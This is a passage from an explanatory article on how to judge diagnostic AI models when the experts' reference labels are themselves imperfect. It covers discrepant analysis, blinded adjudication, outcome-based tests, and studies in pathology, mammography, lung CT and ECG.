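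Subtil and colleagues expected to confirm the method's bad reputation, but found that it often gave the most accurate estimates in their infection example when errors were independent. It overestimated sensitivity by about two to five percentage points, while the "and" composite underestimated sensitivity by one to nine. They also report that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers the method inappropriate for estimating sensitivity and specificity. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, notes that experts typically advise against the method because of its bias.

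Laboratories still use discrepant analysis. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* investigated 62 discrepant results and reported that agreement on positive samples had improved to 95.3%, although 34 of the discrepancies remained unresolved. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* handled the problem better, because it reported the findings of its discrepancy investigation but left the original performance figures unchanged.

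Re-testing the disputed cases is still a good way to find out whether the model or the panel makes fewer errors. Where they agree, both are right or both are wrong, so whichever is right in more than half of the disputed cases makes fewer errors overall. A perfect re-test would have shown that the random model was less accurate than the panel, because the model was right in only 38 of 326 disputes. To estimate sensitivity and specificity, researchers also have to re-test a random sample of the cases on which the model and the panel agree.

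### Two studies in which the reference changed the result

The choice of reference can also determine whether an AI tool seems to help people. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) asked 51 Hungarian high-school students to look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays. Each student did this once alone and once with an AI assistant, at least four weeks apart. The X-rays came from a public repository, and the assistant had been trained on labels from the same repository. The researchers deliberately chose a set of images on which the assistant matched the repository's labels only 70% of the time.

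According to those labels, the students were right 60.4% of the time alone and 65.3% of the time with help. The researchers then asked a radiologist and two trainee radiologists to grade the images without seeing the labels. This panel judged 23 of the 50 images indeterminate. When the other 27 were scored against the panel's diagnoses, the students' accuracy rose only from 78.4% alone to 80.8% with help, and the gain was no longer statistically significant in the main analysis.

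Baltay and colleagues reran the analysis in several ways, which helps show why. An odds ratio above 1 in the table means the students did better with the assistant.

| Images scored | Labels | Odds ratio | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 | Repository | 1.23 | 0.002 |
| 27 determinate | Panel | 1.16 | 0.178 |
| The same 27 | Repository | 1.14 | 0.087 |
| 23 indeterminate | Repository | 1.37 | <0.001 |
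| All 50, indeterminate counted as healthy | Panel | 1.02 | 0.841 |
| All 50, indeterminate counted as diseased | Panel | 1.11 | 0.271 |

On the 27 determinate images, the benefit was small and not significant with either set of labels. The loss of significance therefore came more from leaving out the other 23 images, which accounted for most of the original benefit, than from correcting the labels on the 27. On those 23 images, the assistant's answer moved 116 of the students' decisions towards the repository's label and 26 away from it. This shift was an improvement only if the repository was right about images that the panel could not classify.

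The study shows that the benefit depended on the reference, but not whether the panel or the repository was the better reference. Before discussion, the panel members' agreement on the five-grade scale had a kappa of only 0.181, not far above chance, and 0.381 for a simple choice between diseased and healthy. They also gave higher grades on average than the repository did, so they may just have been more inclined to diagnose arthritis. On the images where the panel and the repository disagreed, the assistant did not agree with the repository especially often.

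Osinski, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of IHC-to-H&E Registration vs H&E-Only Ground Truth Methodologies*, had a more independent check on their experts when they evaluated a model that finds lymphocytes, a kind of immune cell, in slides of lung cancer. Pathologists normally identify these cells by shape on tissue coloured with two general-purpose dyes. A laboratory can also colour lymphocytes specifically, using antibodies that attach to proteins on them.

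Three pathologists marked the cells on 60 slides with the ordinary stain, and the researchers took a consensus. For another 46 slides, the researchers washed out the ordinary stain, applied the antibodies and transferred the resulting labels back to the original image. A pathologist then corrected the software's mistakes. The model found about 28% more cells than the pathologists' consensus and about 3% more than the antibody-based labels. In a pilot on ten slides, pathologists also agreed with one another more on antibody-stained tissue (mean F1 score 0.75) than on ordinary slides (0.58).

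If the antibody-based labels are correct, most of the model's apparent false alarms were cells that the pathologists had failed to mark. This is plausible, but the comparison, which the company Tempus reported in a conference abstract, has two weaknesses. The two sets of labels came from different slides, so differences in the tissue may explain some of the gap. The model had also trained on antibody-based labels, and, as with the prostate models, a model tends to score best on the kind of label it learned from. A fairer test would put both sets of labels on the same slides and include a model trained on the pathologists' marks.

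### Reporting an imperfect reference standard

Readers can judge results like these only if researchers describe how they made the labels. Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, set out what a study of a diagnostic AI model should report. They extended an existing guideline for diagnostic tests, STARD 2015, with 18 new or modified items, after consulting more than 240 people. *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* includes several items that bear on an imperfect reference. Researchers should report:

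- who labelled the data, with what experience, and whether they did so during normal care or afterwards
- what the reference standard was, and why they chose it over any alternatives
- whether the people who applied the reference standard could see the model's answers
- how they handled indeterminate results
- a table of the model's results against those of the reference standard.

The checklist's item on indeterminate results would have mattered a great deal in the knee study, where the handling of 23 images changed the conclusion. The table of results gives the four counts a reader needs to calculate Obradović's bounds. The checklist also covers how developers trained the model, which may help a reader judge whether its errors are likely to resemble the experts'.

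However, researchers can complete every item without estimating how often the reference standard is wrong, or how often the model repeats those errors. *Addressing the need for economic modelling*, which gives guidance for health economists, goes a little further by recommending that researchers state whether their reference test is imperfect and how they dealt with its limitations. The FDA's guidance, as Obradović describes it, lets researchers report "sensitivity" and "specificity" against the best available standard even if it is imperfect. It also states that in a conventional study a new test can never appear better than its reference. A developer who believes a model is more accurate than the panel therefore needs evidence from outside the panel's labels, and the disputed cases are the natural place to start looking for it.

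## Re-examining the cases in dispute

The most direct evidence independent of the panel's labels comes from re-examining the disputed cases, which researchers call adjudication. New reviewers diagnose the slides or scans, or a laboratory tests the tissue in another way. The researchers then count how often the new diagnosis matches the model's and how often it matches the panel's. A careless design can bias the results toward either side, so the important design decisions come before the review begins.

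### Which cases to send

Researchers should choose disputed cases for re-examination at random, including some that only the model labeled diseased and some that only the panel did. Reviewing only the most dramatic disagreements, such as a biopsy that the panel labeled normal and the model labeled cancer, could give a misleading picture of the model's accuracy. In those cases one side has probably made a simple mistake, whereas milder disagreements are more often about where the border between diagnoses lies. A model could be right in nearly all the dramatic cases and wrong in most of the mild ones.

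The reviewers should also get cases on which the model and the panel agree. Re-examining only the disputed cases misses the errors that the model and the panel share. Including agreed cases also helps to conceal what the researchers are looking for. A reviewer who knows that every slide is one that a hospital reported as benign and a model flagged will probably search harder for cancer than usual.

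The sample of agreed cases has to be fairly large. If reviewers re-read *n* randomly chosen agreed cases and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For 300 cases, that upper limit is about 1%.

Researchers can also check more of the agreed cases where an error would matter most. *Colorectal Serrated Neoplasia*, a 12-year review of bowel polyps that did not involve AI, took a similar approach. A second specialist re-read every polyp on which the first reviewer and the original report differed, and every polyp of two types, disputed or not.

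### What the reviewers should not know

Reviewers should not know which diagnosis came from the model, and preferably should see neither diagnosis. If they know, some will defer to the software, as the students in the knee X-ray study often did, and others will resist it. A colleague's signed report can also sway a reviewer. If reviewers must choose between the two diagnoses, the researchers can label them A and B and randomize the order for each case.

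The second specialist in the polyp review did not know the original diagnosis, the first reviewer's opinion or where in the colon the polyp had grown. Some types of polyp are more common in one part of the colon, so a reviewer who knows the location may lean towards the type expected there. But location is also legitimate evidence, and pathologists normally have it. Researchers should hide the location if they want to find out what the slide alone shows, but give reviewers everything a doctor would have if they want to find out which diagnosis would serve the patient better.

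### Who should re-read, and why numbers are not enough

Neither the people who made the labels nor the model's developers should judge the disputes, because both have a stake in the answer. Even without a stake, labelers tend to repeat their earlier diagnoses, including the mistakes, as the skin pathologists probably did when they unknowingly re-read their own slides.

Adding reviewers, like adding votes to a label, corrects individual mistakes but not shared ones. Suppose that everyone with a certain training misreads one type of case that makes up 5% of the total, and that each reviewer independently misreads 20% of the rest. A majority of three is then wrong in about 15% of all cases and a majority of nine in about 7%, but no number of reviewers can bring the figure below 5%. The larger panel would also be unanimous on a larger share of its remaining mistakes, which would make them look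 more trustworthy.

A different kind of test can correct errors that similarly trained experts share. Suppose the panel mistakes a tumour with small, scattered cells for inflammation, and the evidence so far gives even odds that a disputed biopsy is this tumour or benign tissue. Another pathologist with the same training would call it benign in either case, so that opinion wouldn't change the odds. A stain that colours 90% of such tumours and 5% of benign tissue would. If the stain colours the biopsy, the odds of a tumour rise to 0.90/0.05, or 18 to 1. If it doesn't, they fall to 0.10/0.95, or about 1 to 9.5.

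The stain is useful evidence because its errors have different causes from the pathologists'. A gene test or another imaging method can serve the same purpose. Swedish researchers, for example, used molecular tests to re-evaluate childhood brain tumours. But the test must also be relevant to the condition being diagnosed. Some mutations typical of prostate cancer also occur in tissue that looks normal, so finding one would not prove that the model was right to diagnose dangerous cancer in a biopsy.

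### Letting reviewers say they cannot tell

Reviewers should record how confident they are and be free to give no diagnosis. If they must choose, their guesses count as much as confident diagnoses when researchers tally how often the model or the consensus was right. However, researchers can distort the result just as badly by dropping the cases that reviewers found hard without reporting it.

UEG's *Diagnostic performance and agreement of auditors* (2025), a summary of a poster at a European gastroenterology congress, shows how large that effect can be. Expert endoscopists audited 487 tiny polyps to test how well experts could check diagnostic software. Laboratory pathology had identified 266 of the polyps as adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The researchers compared three experts working independently with two experts whose disagreements a referee settled.

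| Method | Adenomas evaluated | Sensitivity among those evaluated | Share of all 266 recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent experts | 160 | 99.4% | 60% |
| Two experts and a referee | 266 | 88.7% | 89% |

The method that used three independent experts left out 106 adenomas, which is the only reason the experts seem almost infallible. Agreement between experts (kappa) was 0.89 for adenomas diagnosed with high confidence and 0.52 overall, so an expert's confidence helped predict whether other experts would share the diagnosis. The safest practice is to keep every case in the denominator, report the undecided ones separately, and show how the result would change if all of them were decided in the model's favor or all in the panel's.

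### Deciding beforehand what counts as a win

Suppose a polyp is reported as normal, a model classifies it as cancer, and the reviewers decide that it is mildly abnormal. Both classifications were wrong, but someone defending the report could argue that the patient did not need urgent treatment, and someone defending the model could argue that there was something to find. Unless the researchers decided beforehand how to score such cases, either side can count this one in its favor.

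They should also decide how large a margin they need. If the model and the panel were equally good at disputed cases, one or the other would still be judged right in at least 27 of 40 disputes about 4% of the time. A 24 to 16 split would be very weak evidence that either is better.

Some errors in disputed cases are also more serious than others. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, pathologists reviewed slides alongside a model's predictions. They disagreed with the model in 32% of cases, and about 30% of those disagreements corrected a mistake by the model. In its most serious errors, the model labeled three cases of high-grade dysplasia, a severe abnormality short of cancer, as carcinoma. The pathologists corrected all three, although the model had given two of them a high confidence score.

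The disputes in which the model was right and the pathologists were wrong were mostly about whether tissue was normal or had low-grade dysplasia, a distinction the researchers consider very subjective and of little clinical importance. The pathologists were right in the disputes most likely to change a patient's treatment, so counting all disputes equally could have favoured the model. The pathologists could see the model's answers, so they may have disagreed with it less often than they would have unaided.

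### Bowel polyps: new eyes on the same slides

Julbo, Henriksen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable classification of polyps based on artificial intelligence*, followed much of this procedure. To spare pathologists some of the routine slides from bowel cancer screening, they built a model called POLARIS and trained it on 15,079 slide images from 2,993 patients in the UK screening programme, using pathologists' existing diagnoses as labels. POLARIS sorts slides into five classes of rising risk, then into two groups according to whether a pathologist needs to review them. The group that needs no review consists of normal tissue and tubular adenomas with low-grade dysplasia, a common and mild abnormality.

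The researchers tested POLARIS on 10,842 images from a hospital in Cheltenham. It flagged 98.9% of the polyps with high-grade dysplasia or cancer and cleared 83.0% of the low-risk ones. Three experienced pathologists then independently assessed the cases in which its prediction differed most from the clinical diagnosis, and reached a consensus without seeing the model's output. The consensus supported the model in 92.5% of these cases.

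In *POLARIS*, a podcast episode about the study, Zuraw gives the count as 37 of 40 and adds that the reviewers could not see the original diagnosis either. One of the 37 was a slide that the patient's record described as normal. POLARIS had put it in the highest-risk class, and the three pathologists agreed.

That margin is too wide to be luck, and the panel couldn't see the model's output, so it is unlikely to have deferred to it. But the panel reviewed only 40 cases, all from the most extreme disagreements, where simple mistakes are most likely. The confidence intervals suggest that the test included about 3,000 low-risk polyps, of which POLARIS flagged about 500. The panel's verdict is therefore weak evidence about the several hundred milder disagreements.

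The model was also compared with routine diagnoses rather than an expert consensus. The three reviewers were experts correcting everyday reports, and most of their corrections matched the diagnoses POLARIS had already made. This would be expected if the errors in its training labels were random and averaged out. It is good evidence that the model can find errors in pathologists' reports. The reviewers decided against the model in three cases, which shows that the review could catch its errors too. However, the review could not have revealed an error that the three reviewers shared with the people who wrote the reports.

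Re-examination turned up one dispute over the border between low-grade and high-grade dysplasia. According to Zuraw, the panel had diagnosed high-grade dysplasia on a slide that POLARIS rated low-risk, so the slide counted against the model. When the pathologists looked again months later, no longer blinded, two leaned towards low-grade and one argued for high-grade. Recording the slide as undecided would have been more accurate than counting it against either the model or the panel.

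The panel did not re-read a sample of the slides that both the model and the original pathologist had considered low-risk, which numbered about 2,500 by the same estimate. If 1% of them contained high-grade dysplasia or cancer, there would be 25 missed cases beyond the three or so already known, and the model's sensitivity would fall from 99% to about 91%. These slides deserve particular attention because no pathologist would look at them in the model's intended use.

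### Prostate biopsies: a stain for the doubtful cores

A stain can resolve some disagreements that another reading of the same slide would only repeat. Balcı (2026), in *Revision 1 — Reproducible Analysis Pipeline*, documents a comparison of the AI program Paige Prostate with the original pathology reports on 829 needle cores, the thin strips of tissue removed in a prostate biopsy. A senior pathologist re-graded the cores where the program and the report disagreed. The final reference standard contained 209 cancers, 619 benign cores and one suspicious core.

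Some of the cancers were in cores that the original report had called benign. The reference diagnosis changed after immunohistochemistry, a form of antibody staining that pathologists often use on prostate tissue to look for basal cells, which cancerous glands lack. Staining also confirmed cancer in a core that the report had called only suspicious and the program had labelled tumour. According to the notes, the pathologist had probably missed something in another core, but the tissue blocks were no longer available. A laboratory that expects to re-examine disputed cases should therefore keep the tissue.

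Four other pathologists read 810 of the cores, with and without the program's help, and could request an immunohistochemical stain or a consultation instead of giving a diagnosis. They often did so when the core was difficult. For 67 of the cores labeled cancer in the reference, at least one of the pathologists, the program or the original report gave no grade. The pathologists' ungraded readings of these cores comprised 74 requests for a stain, 55 benign diagnoses and six requests for a consultation. If the form had offered only "benign" and "cancer", the pathologists would have had to guess in the 80 readings where they requested a stain or a consultation.

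*Independent real‐world application of a clinical‐grade automated prostate cancer detection system* (da Silva, Pereira and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of the same program, applied it to biopsies from outside the setting where its developers had built it. According to Paige, the company that makes the program, it identified four cases with areas of cancer that neither the local nor the central pathologists had diagnosed. That both groups missed these areas suggests that they were hard to see, or that the pathologists shared a habit of discounting them. Re-reading the biopsies can show that cancer was there, but not which explanation is correct.

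Re-reading can reveal slips by the pathologist or the program and, with the stain, it can also reveal some systematic errors. The stain can confirm that a tumour is cancer, but it can't settle a dispute about categories because it doesn't show whether the tumour will ever spread.

In Balcı's comparison, the reference standard keeps the report's diagnosis wherever the program's diagnosis matched it. If both missed a cancer, the core therefore counts as benign and both count as correct. Suppose that the two had matched from the start on 600 of the 619 benign cores. If the senior pathologist had stained 100 of these at random and found no cancer, up to about 3% of the 600, or 18 cores, could still have contained cancer, a noticeable addition to the 209 known cancers. The four pathologists' readings included cores on which the report and the program matched, so the project already had some of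 the data for such a check, but the reference standard is based on the senior pathologist's re-grading, not on those readings.

### Mammograms: another instrument

The strongest of these studies tested MRI scans on women whose mammograms radiologists had already cleared. Sweden's screening programme gives women aged 40 to 74 a mammogram every two years. At Karolinska University Hospital, two radiologists assess each mammogram, but their readings are not independent because the second can see the first's decision. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* (Salim, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports the first results of ScreenTrustMRI, a randomised trial at the hospital. The trial offered places to women whose mammograms had been cleared by the radiologists but given a very high score by an AI tool. Half of those who agreed were randomly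 assigned to an MRI scan, which detects breast cancer more reliably than a mammogram.

| Stage | Women |
|---|---|
| AI scored the mammogram | 59,354 |
| Eligible, with a very high score | 4,103 |
| Agreed to take part | 1,315 |
| Randomised to MRI | 663 |
| Had the MRI | 559 |
| Suspicious or uncertain finding on MRI | 95 |
| Had a biopsy | 71 |
| Cancer | 36 |

MRI led to 36 cancer diagnoses, or 64 per 1,000 women scanned. Most of the cancers were invasive, with a median size of 13 millimetres. The diagnosis rate may be slightly too low, because 24 women with MRI findings had no biopsy and their follow-up was incomplete. An earlier Dutch trial, DENSE, which chose women for MRI by breast density, found 16.5 cancers per 1,000.

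The AI's high scores for the other 523 women were not mistakes, because a high score means only that a woman is more likely than others to have a cancer that the mammogram missed, not that she has one. The score combines three models, which estimate the risk of developing cancer within five years, how easily the breast tissue could hide a tumour, and whether the image shows signs of cancer. For 16 of the 36 cancers, the risk or tissue score was higher than the score for signs of cancer. In many of these cases, the AI may have identified a breast for which a mammogram was unreliable, rather than a tumour that the radiologists overlooked.

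The trial can therefore show that the clear result was wrong without showing why. A radiologist may have missed a visible tumour, radiologists in general may not know the sign that the AI picked up, or the tumour may have left no mark on the mammogram. Salim and colleagues plan to have radiologists re-read the mammograms, which should help to identify the visible tumours that were missed. The trial offers little help with a dispute about what should count as cancer, because pathologists made the final diagnosis from biopsies and any error in their criteria would affect the results.

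The two radiologists who read the MRI scans were not blinded, and one of them, Fredrik Strand, was the trial's senior author. They knew that every woman scanned had a high score, which may have made them more likely to see something suspicious. The biopsies limit the effect of any such bias, since a false suspicion would usually lead to a benign result. The researchers could have blinded the readers by mixing in scans from women with low scores.

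Because the trial assigned women to the two groups at random, comparing their outcomes provides a further check that does not depend on how anyone read the MRI scans. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) counts a failure of early detection if a woman had a cancer diagnosed between screenings, an invasive tumour larger than 15 millimetres, or cancer in the lymph nodes. Over 27 months, the group without MRI had 26.1 failures per 1,000 women and the group with MRI had 4.8, or about 17 women and three women respectively. The AI had therefore identified women whose clear mammograms were unusually likely to be misleading. MRI found considerably more cancers than the 14 or so failures it seems to have prevented, and some of the additional cancers might never have caused harm.

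The agreed cases here are the women whom both the radiologists and the AI considered low-risk. They had no MRI in the trial, but the researchers followed them. The Swedish news report *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar* (Gudmundsson, 2026) gives their rate of delayed detection as just under 3 per 1,000, about a ninth of the rate among high-scoring women without MRI. The risk to each woman is low, but the group is very large. The report's updated totals show that 4,555 of 59,810 women had a high score, leaving about 55,000 with lower scores. If the reported rates hold for everyone in each group, about 160 delayed cancers would occur among the lower-scoring women and about 120 among the high-scoring women if none of them had an MRI. More than half of the delayed cancers would then be in women about whom the radiologists and the AI had agreed. Even that count includes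 only tumours found within 27 months. The researchers would have had to scan a random sample of the low-scoring women too to learn how many more tumours an MRI would have revealed.

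## Testing the rival classification against what happens to patients

When a model and a panel draw the boundary of a disease in different places, researchers can follow the patients who fall between the two boundaries and see who becomes ill. Re-examining the tissue cannot show which boundary is better. If the model's category is the better predictor of illness, it should provide information about these patients' outcomes that the panel's diagnosis does not.

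The important measure is how much the model's category adds to the panel's diagnosis in predicting outcomes, and only the disputed cases can show this. Predicting outcomes well overall isn't enough, because a model that copied the panel exactly would predict them as well as the panel does, and a model that copied most of the panel's diagnoses would do nearly as well.

### The concordance index and the hazard ratio

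In any long study, some patients move away or reach the end of the study before they have the outcome being studied. Statisticians call these patients censored. Two common measures account for them.

The concordance index, or C-index, is the share of comparable pairs of patients in which the one with the higher predicted risk had the event first. A pair is comparable only if researchers know which patient had the event first. Suppose Anna dies after two years, Ben leaves the study after three, and Carl dies after five. Researchers can compare Anna with both men, because both outlived her, but they can't compare Ben with Carl, because they don't know whether Ben died before Carl. If a model gave Anna a higher risk than Carl but a lower one than Ben, it ranked one of the two comparable pairs correctly, and its C-index is 0.5. Guessing also gives 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking gives 1.

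The hazard is the rate at which an event happens among people who have not yet had it. A hazard ratio of 2 means that one group is having the event at twice the rate of another. Researchers usually estimate it by Cox regression, which can include both classifications at once:

hazard = baseline hazard × exp(*a* × experts + *b* × model).

Here "experts" and "model" each equal 1 for a positive diagnosis and 0 for a negative one. The hazard ratio exp(*b*) compares patients who have the same diagnosis from the experts but different ones from the model. If it is 1, the model's diagnosis adds no information about outcomes beyond the experts' diagnosis. Likewise, exp(*a*) measures what the experts' diagnosis adds to the model's.

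### What a useful disagreement looks like

Suppose the experts and the model each classify 1,000 patients, and researchers follow all of them for five years. The table shows how many become ill in two hypothetical scenarios.

| Positive diagnosis from | Patients | Ill, if the model's category is the right one | Ill, if the model adds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 160 | 48 (30%) | 48 (30%) |
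| Model only | 40 | 12 (30%) | 2 (5%) |
| Experts only | 40 | 2 (5%) | 12 (30%) |
| Neither | 760 | 38 (5%) | 38 (5%) |

In the last column, a patient's risk depends only on the experts' diagnosis. Yet 50 of the 200 patients the model flagged became ill (25%), compared with 50 of the 800 it cleared (6.25%). A developer could truthfully report that flagged patients had four times the risk of cleared patients, although the whole difference comes from patients whom the experts had already classified correctly.

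The C-index can also hide which category is right. If we count only whether each patient became ill within five years, it is the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.72 for the right category and 0.67 for the wrong one. The gap is small even though risk differs sixfold among the 80 disputed patients, because they are a small share of the 1,000. Researchers should therefore report the disputed groups separately and include enough patients in them. A split of 12 cases against 2 would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, but with a quarter as many patients the split would be about 3 against 0 or 1, which is weak evidence.

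Results are often mixed. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiogram model for predicting heart failure with preserved ejection fraction* (2025) tested a model for a form of heart failure in which the heart fills poorly but pumps out a normal share of its blood. Over a median of four years, patients the model flagged had 6.3 times the hazard of cardiac death or admission for heart failure of those it did not flag. The event rate was 5.3% among patients with both the diagnosis and a positive result from the model, 2.5% with the diagnosis alone, 0.5% with a positive result alone and 0.2% with neither. The model separated worse cases from milder ones among patients who had the diagnosis, but the results gave little sign that doctors had missed many dangerous cases among the rest.

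### Prostate grades and deaths from prostate cancer

In *Development and validation of a deep learning algorithm for improving Gleason scoring* (2019), Nagpal, Foote and colleagues trained a model on 112 million small, pathologist-labelled image patches to grade prostate tumours. They tested it on slides of prostates removed from 331 men. The model's grade matched that of specialists in such tumours on 70% of the slides, compared with an average of 61% for 29 general pathologists.

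The researchers also tested how well the grades predicted whose cancer would return or progress. The C-index was 0.63 for the general pathologists, 0.65 for the model and 0.69 for the specialists. The model therefore ranked between the two groups of doctors, as it had on agreement with the specialists. This is some evidence that the specialists' grades were a good standard, but no evidence that the model improved on them. When the researchers replaced the grades with the percentage of tumour in each growth pattern, the model did about as well as the specialists (0.697 against 0.690). Adding an intermediate pattern that pathologists do not use raised the model's C-index to 0.704, a gain too small to mean much.

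A larger study, *Predicting prostate cancer specific-mortality with artificial intelligence-based Gleason grading* (Wulczyn, Nagpal and colleagues, 2021), tested the approach against deaths from the disease. The researchers trained a new model on the earlier project's labelled slides and applied it to 2,807 men who had surgery in Graz, Austria, half of whom had at least 13 years of follow-up. The model measured how much of each tumour showed each growth pattern, and the researchers converted these percentages into a risk of dying of prostate cancer. The original pathology reports included a grade for 1,517 of the men, 53 of whom died of the disease. Among these 1,517, the C-index was 0.87 for the model's score and 0.79 for the pathologists' grades, a difference of 0.08 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.15). These figures are higher than those in the 2019 study because the patients and the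 outcome were different, so only comparisons within one study are meaningful.

Pathologists had given 436 men one of the three highest grades. The model put 181 of them in its two lowest risk groups, and none of the 181 died of prostate cancer. Their true risk could still be nearly 2%, but the pathologists had placed them among the most dangerous cases. Averaging the pathologists' grades with the model's five risk groups gave a C-index of 0.86, compared with 0.85 for the model's groups alone, so their grades added almost nothing.

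The comparison favoured the model in some ways. The researchers fitted its risk score to deaths among the same men, leaving out one man at a time, but did not tune the pathologists' grades in this way. This is less worrying because converting the percentages directly into standard grades gave similar results. A bigger limitation is that the researchers compared the model with routine reports, written while the grading rules were changing, and not with a panel of specialists.

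The model also used the pathologists' own growth patterns. It examined every patch of tissue on about 30 slides per man, which no pathologist has time to do. Its success therefore looks more like careful measurement of the existing category than the discovery of a new one. *Artificial intelligence unravels interpretable malignancy grades of prostate cancer on histology images* (2024) does describe a new classification, with four AI-derived risk groups that predicted outcomes better than the five existing grades. It used data from 2,647 surgical patients with at least ten years of follow-up. Such evidence is still less common than comparisons with doctors. *Artificial intelligence in prostate biopsy*, a 2026 review, supports automated grading mainly by citing its agreement with specialists.

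### Lung scans that radiologists could not classify

Radiologists examine CT scans of scarred lungs for a pattern called usual interstitial pneumonia (UIP), which points to idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a progressive disease with a poor outlook. Guidelines sort the scans into definite UIP, probable UIP, indeterminate, and alternative diagnosis. In *Deep Learning-based Outcome Prediction in Progressive Fibrotic Lung Disease*, Walsh, Mackintosh and colleagues (2022) tested SOFIA, a model trained to sort scans into these categories. They compared it with two radiologists on scans of 504 patients from an Australian registry, using survival without a lung transplant as the outcome.

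The researchers grouped SOFIA's and the radiologists' probabilities of definite UIP into five bands each, then put both into one Cox regression together with the extent of the scarring. Each step up SOFIA's scale was associated with a 31% higher hazard (95% confidence interval 19% to 44%), and each step up the radiologists' scale with a 7% higher hazard, which could have been chance. Among the 83 patients whose scans the radiologists had classed as indeterminate, each step up SOFIA's scale was associated with a 73% higher hazard, so the model could distinguish levels of risk within a group that the radiologists could not separate.

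SOFIA's advantage came from its finer scale and does not show that it drew the border of UIP in a better place. When the researchers used the four guideline categories instead of probabilities, neither SOFIA's categories nor the radiologists' predicted survival after adjustment for the extent of scarring (hazard ratios 1.02 and 1.04). The radiologists had given 73% of the scans a probability of either 0% or 100%, which discarded information about doubtful cases. Doctors could also already get much of the prognostic information from two existing scores based largely on lung function. Those scores gave a C-index of 0.71, and adding SOFIA raised it to 0.73.

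Fermoyle, Mackintosh and colleagues (2026), in *Deep‐Learning Algorithm Diagnostic Support for Usual Interstitial Pneumonia Pattern Recognition*, came closer to testing the disputed cases directly. They asked 312 radiologists and lung doctors to classify 203 scans, then showed them SOFIA's output and let them revise their answers. The majority first placed 47 scans outside the two UIP categories, but moved 16 of them into those categories after seeing the output. These 16 patients died or needed a transplant at 1.88 times the rate of the other 31, but the confidence interval ran from 0.86 to 4.13. The result slightly favours the model's classifications, but there were too few patients to be conclusive.

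The scans also came from the same Australian registry, so this was not an independent replication. The evidence for SABRE, a newer model that measures the airways, is not independent either. EMJ's *AI Model Improves Survival Prediction in Patients with Fibrotic Lung Disease* describes a study of 1,744 patients that drew partly on the same registry.

Outcomes can also support the experts' labels. Westbury, Fuggle and colleagues (2023), in *Machine learning as an adjunct to expert observation*, compared a model's grades of knee arthritis with human observers' in 359 people aged 71 to 80. Among men, the observers' grades distinguished those with knee pain from those without better than the model's did (AUC 0.68 against 0.57). Among women, the two did about equally well. The model and the observers gave the same grade only half the time, and when they disagreed, the model seems to have been wrong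 more often, at least for the men.

### Heart recordings and their "false positives"

Zachi Attia and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic trained a model to tell whether the heart pumps weakly from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Their labels came from ultrasound scans, which measure the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat. A value of 50% or more is usually normal. According to Mayo Clinic (2019), they developed the model on 44,959 pairs of ECGs and scans and tested it on 52,870 other patients. It detected low ejection fractions, using a cut-off of 35%, with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 86%. Patients it flagged despite a normal scan had about five times the usual risk of later developing a low ejection fraction, or four times according to a Mayo Clinic press release.

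*AI Applications in Electrocardiography for Ischemic and Structural Heart Disease* (2026) reports that 59% of the model's false positives were patients with an ejection fraction between 35% and 49%, which is below normal but above the cut-off. In those cases, the disagreement between the model's result and the scan was mainly about where to set the cut-off. That cannot explain the later illness among people whose scans were normal.

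Researchers have since found the same pattern with other models, including the one in *Artificial intelligence-based identification of left ventricular systolic dysfunction from 12-lead electrocardiograms* (2023). *Artificial Intelligence–Enabled ECG Screening for LVSD in LBBB* (2025) covers patients with a block in the heart's electrical wiring. Of those with a false positive, 38% later developed weak heart function, compared with 8.5% of those with normal results from both the model and the scan. The median follow-up was only 117 days, so many of these hearts may already have been weakening. In their review *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* (2026), Bollmann, Pradler and colleagues accept that such models can identify people at higher risk despite a normal scan.

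In *Artificial intelligence analysis of the single-lead ECG predicts long-term clinical outcomes* (2025), Alrumayh, Bächtiger and colleagues followed 1,007 London patients for two years. They used a commercial version of the Mayo model that works with a single-lead ECG recorded by a stethoscope. The outcome was death, a heart attack, a stroke or mini-stroke, or admission for heart failure. Subtracting their figures for patients with normal scans from those for all patients gives a four-cell table.

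| Ejection fraction on the scan | Model's prediction | Patients | Had an event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | Weak | 133 | 60 (45%) |
| 50% or more | Weak | 206 | 56 (27%) |
| Below 50% | Not weak | 42 | 5 (12%) |
| 50% or more | Not weak | 626 | 75 (12%) |

Among patients with normal scans, those the model flagged had more than twice the event rate of the others. Patients with a low ejection fraction whom the model cleared did no worse than patients whom both the model and the scan cleared. But the first group had only 42 patients, and 27 of them had an ejection fraction between 41% and 49%, which the model was not designed to flag. The paper also reports no significant difference in events among the four groups formed with the 40% cut-off (P = 0.12), which is hard to reconcile with these counts.

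The importance of the disputed group depends on who takes the test. In *Multisite, External Validation of an AI-Enabled ECG Algorithm* (2026), which used American hospital records, 30.5% of the flagged patients had a low ejection fraction. In *Artificial Intelligence–Driven Electrocardiogram Screening for Asymptomatic Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction*, Rhee, Kang and colleagues (2026) applied another model to 60,711 ECGs from routine health checks in Seoul. It flagged 377, and the ejection fraction was above 40% in 348 of them. Almost everyone flagged in a screening programme like this is a disputed case, and because these people are so healthy, even a fivefold relative risk may mean a low absolute risk.

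### When outcomes mislead

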